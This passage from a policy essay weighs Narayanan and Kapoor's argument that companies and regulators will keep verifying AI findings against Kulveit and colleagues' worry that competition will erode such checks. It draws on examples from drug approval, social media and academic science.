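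Their example of the opposite outcome is social media. TikTok's success pressured its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond. It is hard to prove that an algorithm harmed a particular person, so companies seldom pay for the damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that requiring a person to approve every AI decision will usually fail, because the person starts approving everything automatically or a less safe competitor wins. They would instead have people audit AI systems before use, monitor them and step in when something looks wrong. For AI-generated findings, this would mean checking a sample thoroughly and putting more effort into surprising or dangerous claims. That could work well if the sample were random and large enough, but it would miss many individual errors.

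On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, drug companies and aircraft makers should keep checking AI findings, because an error would lose them a licence, a lawsuit or their customers. The vaccine pledge and Takeda's trials support this. The account gives much less reassurance about academic science, because a reader who loses a year to a false result can rarely make its author compensate them. *Could AI slow science?* argues that software companies correct mistakes or lose customers, whereas scientists have few incentives to correct published errors, which often last for years. It reports that machine learning had led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields even before generative AI, and that none of over 400 papers on using AI to diagnose Covid-19 produced a clinically useful tool.

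Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about countries is weaker. They see no straightforward reason for governments to race each other towards lower safety, because accidents mostly harm a country's own people. They point out that nuclear weapons led to an arms race but nuclear power didn't. However, Russia and China released vaccines early to their own populations, and Russia did so partly for prestige. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly leave out military AI, where the people who waive a test can most easily hide its results.

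More recently, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to change more slowly. They do not want to protect every existing check. In medicine, they ask whether companies could test drugs faster, including by computer simulation, instead of treating slow trials as fixed. A faster test would relax verification only if it caught fewer errors, which is the kind of change Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to lobby for.

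The disagreement is therefore largely about whether regulators can distinguish those two kinds of test and refuse the worse one. In 2020 the FDA published its vaccine rule against the wishes of the White House. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In 2026 the US government cited competition with China as a reason to start drug trials sooner, which is the pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe. So far that pressure has reduced paperwork more than evidence requirements.
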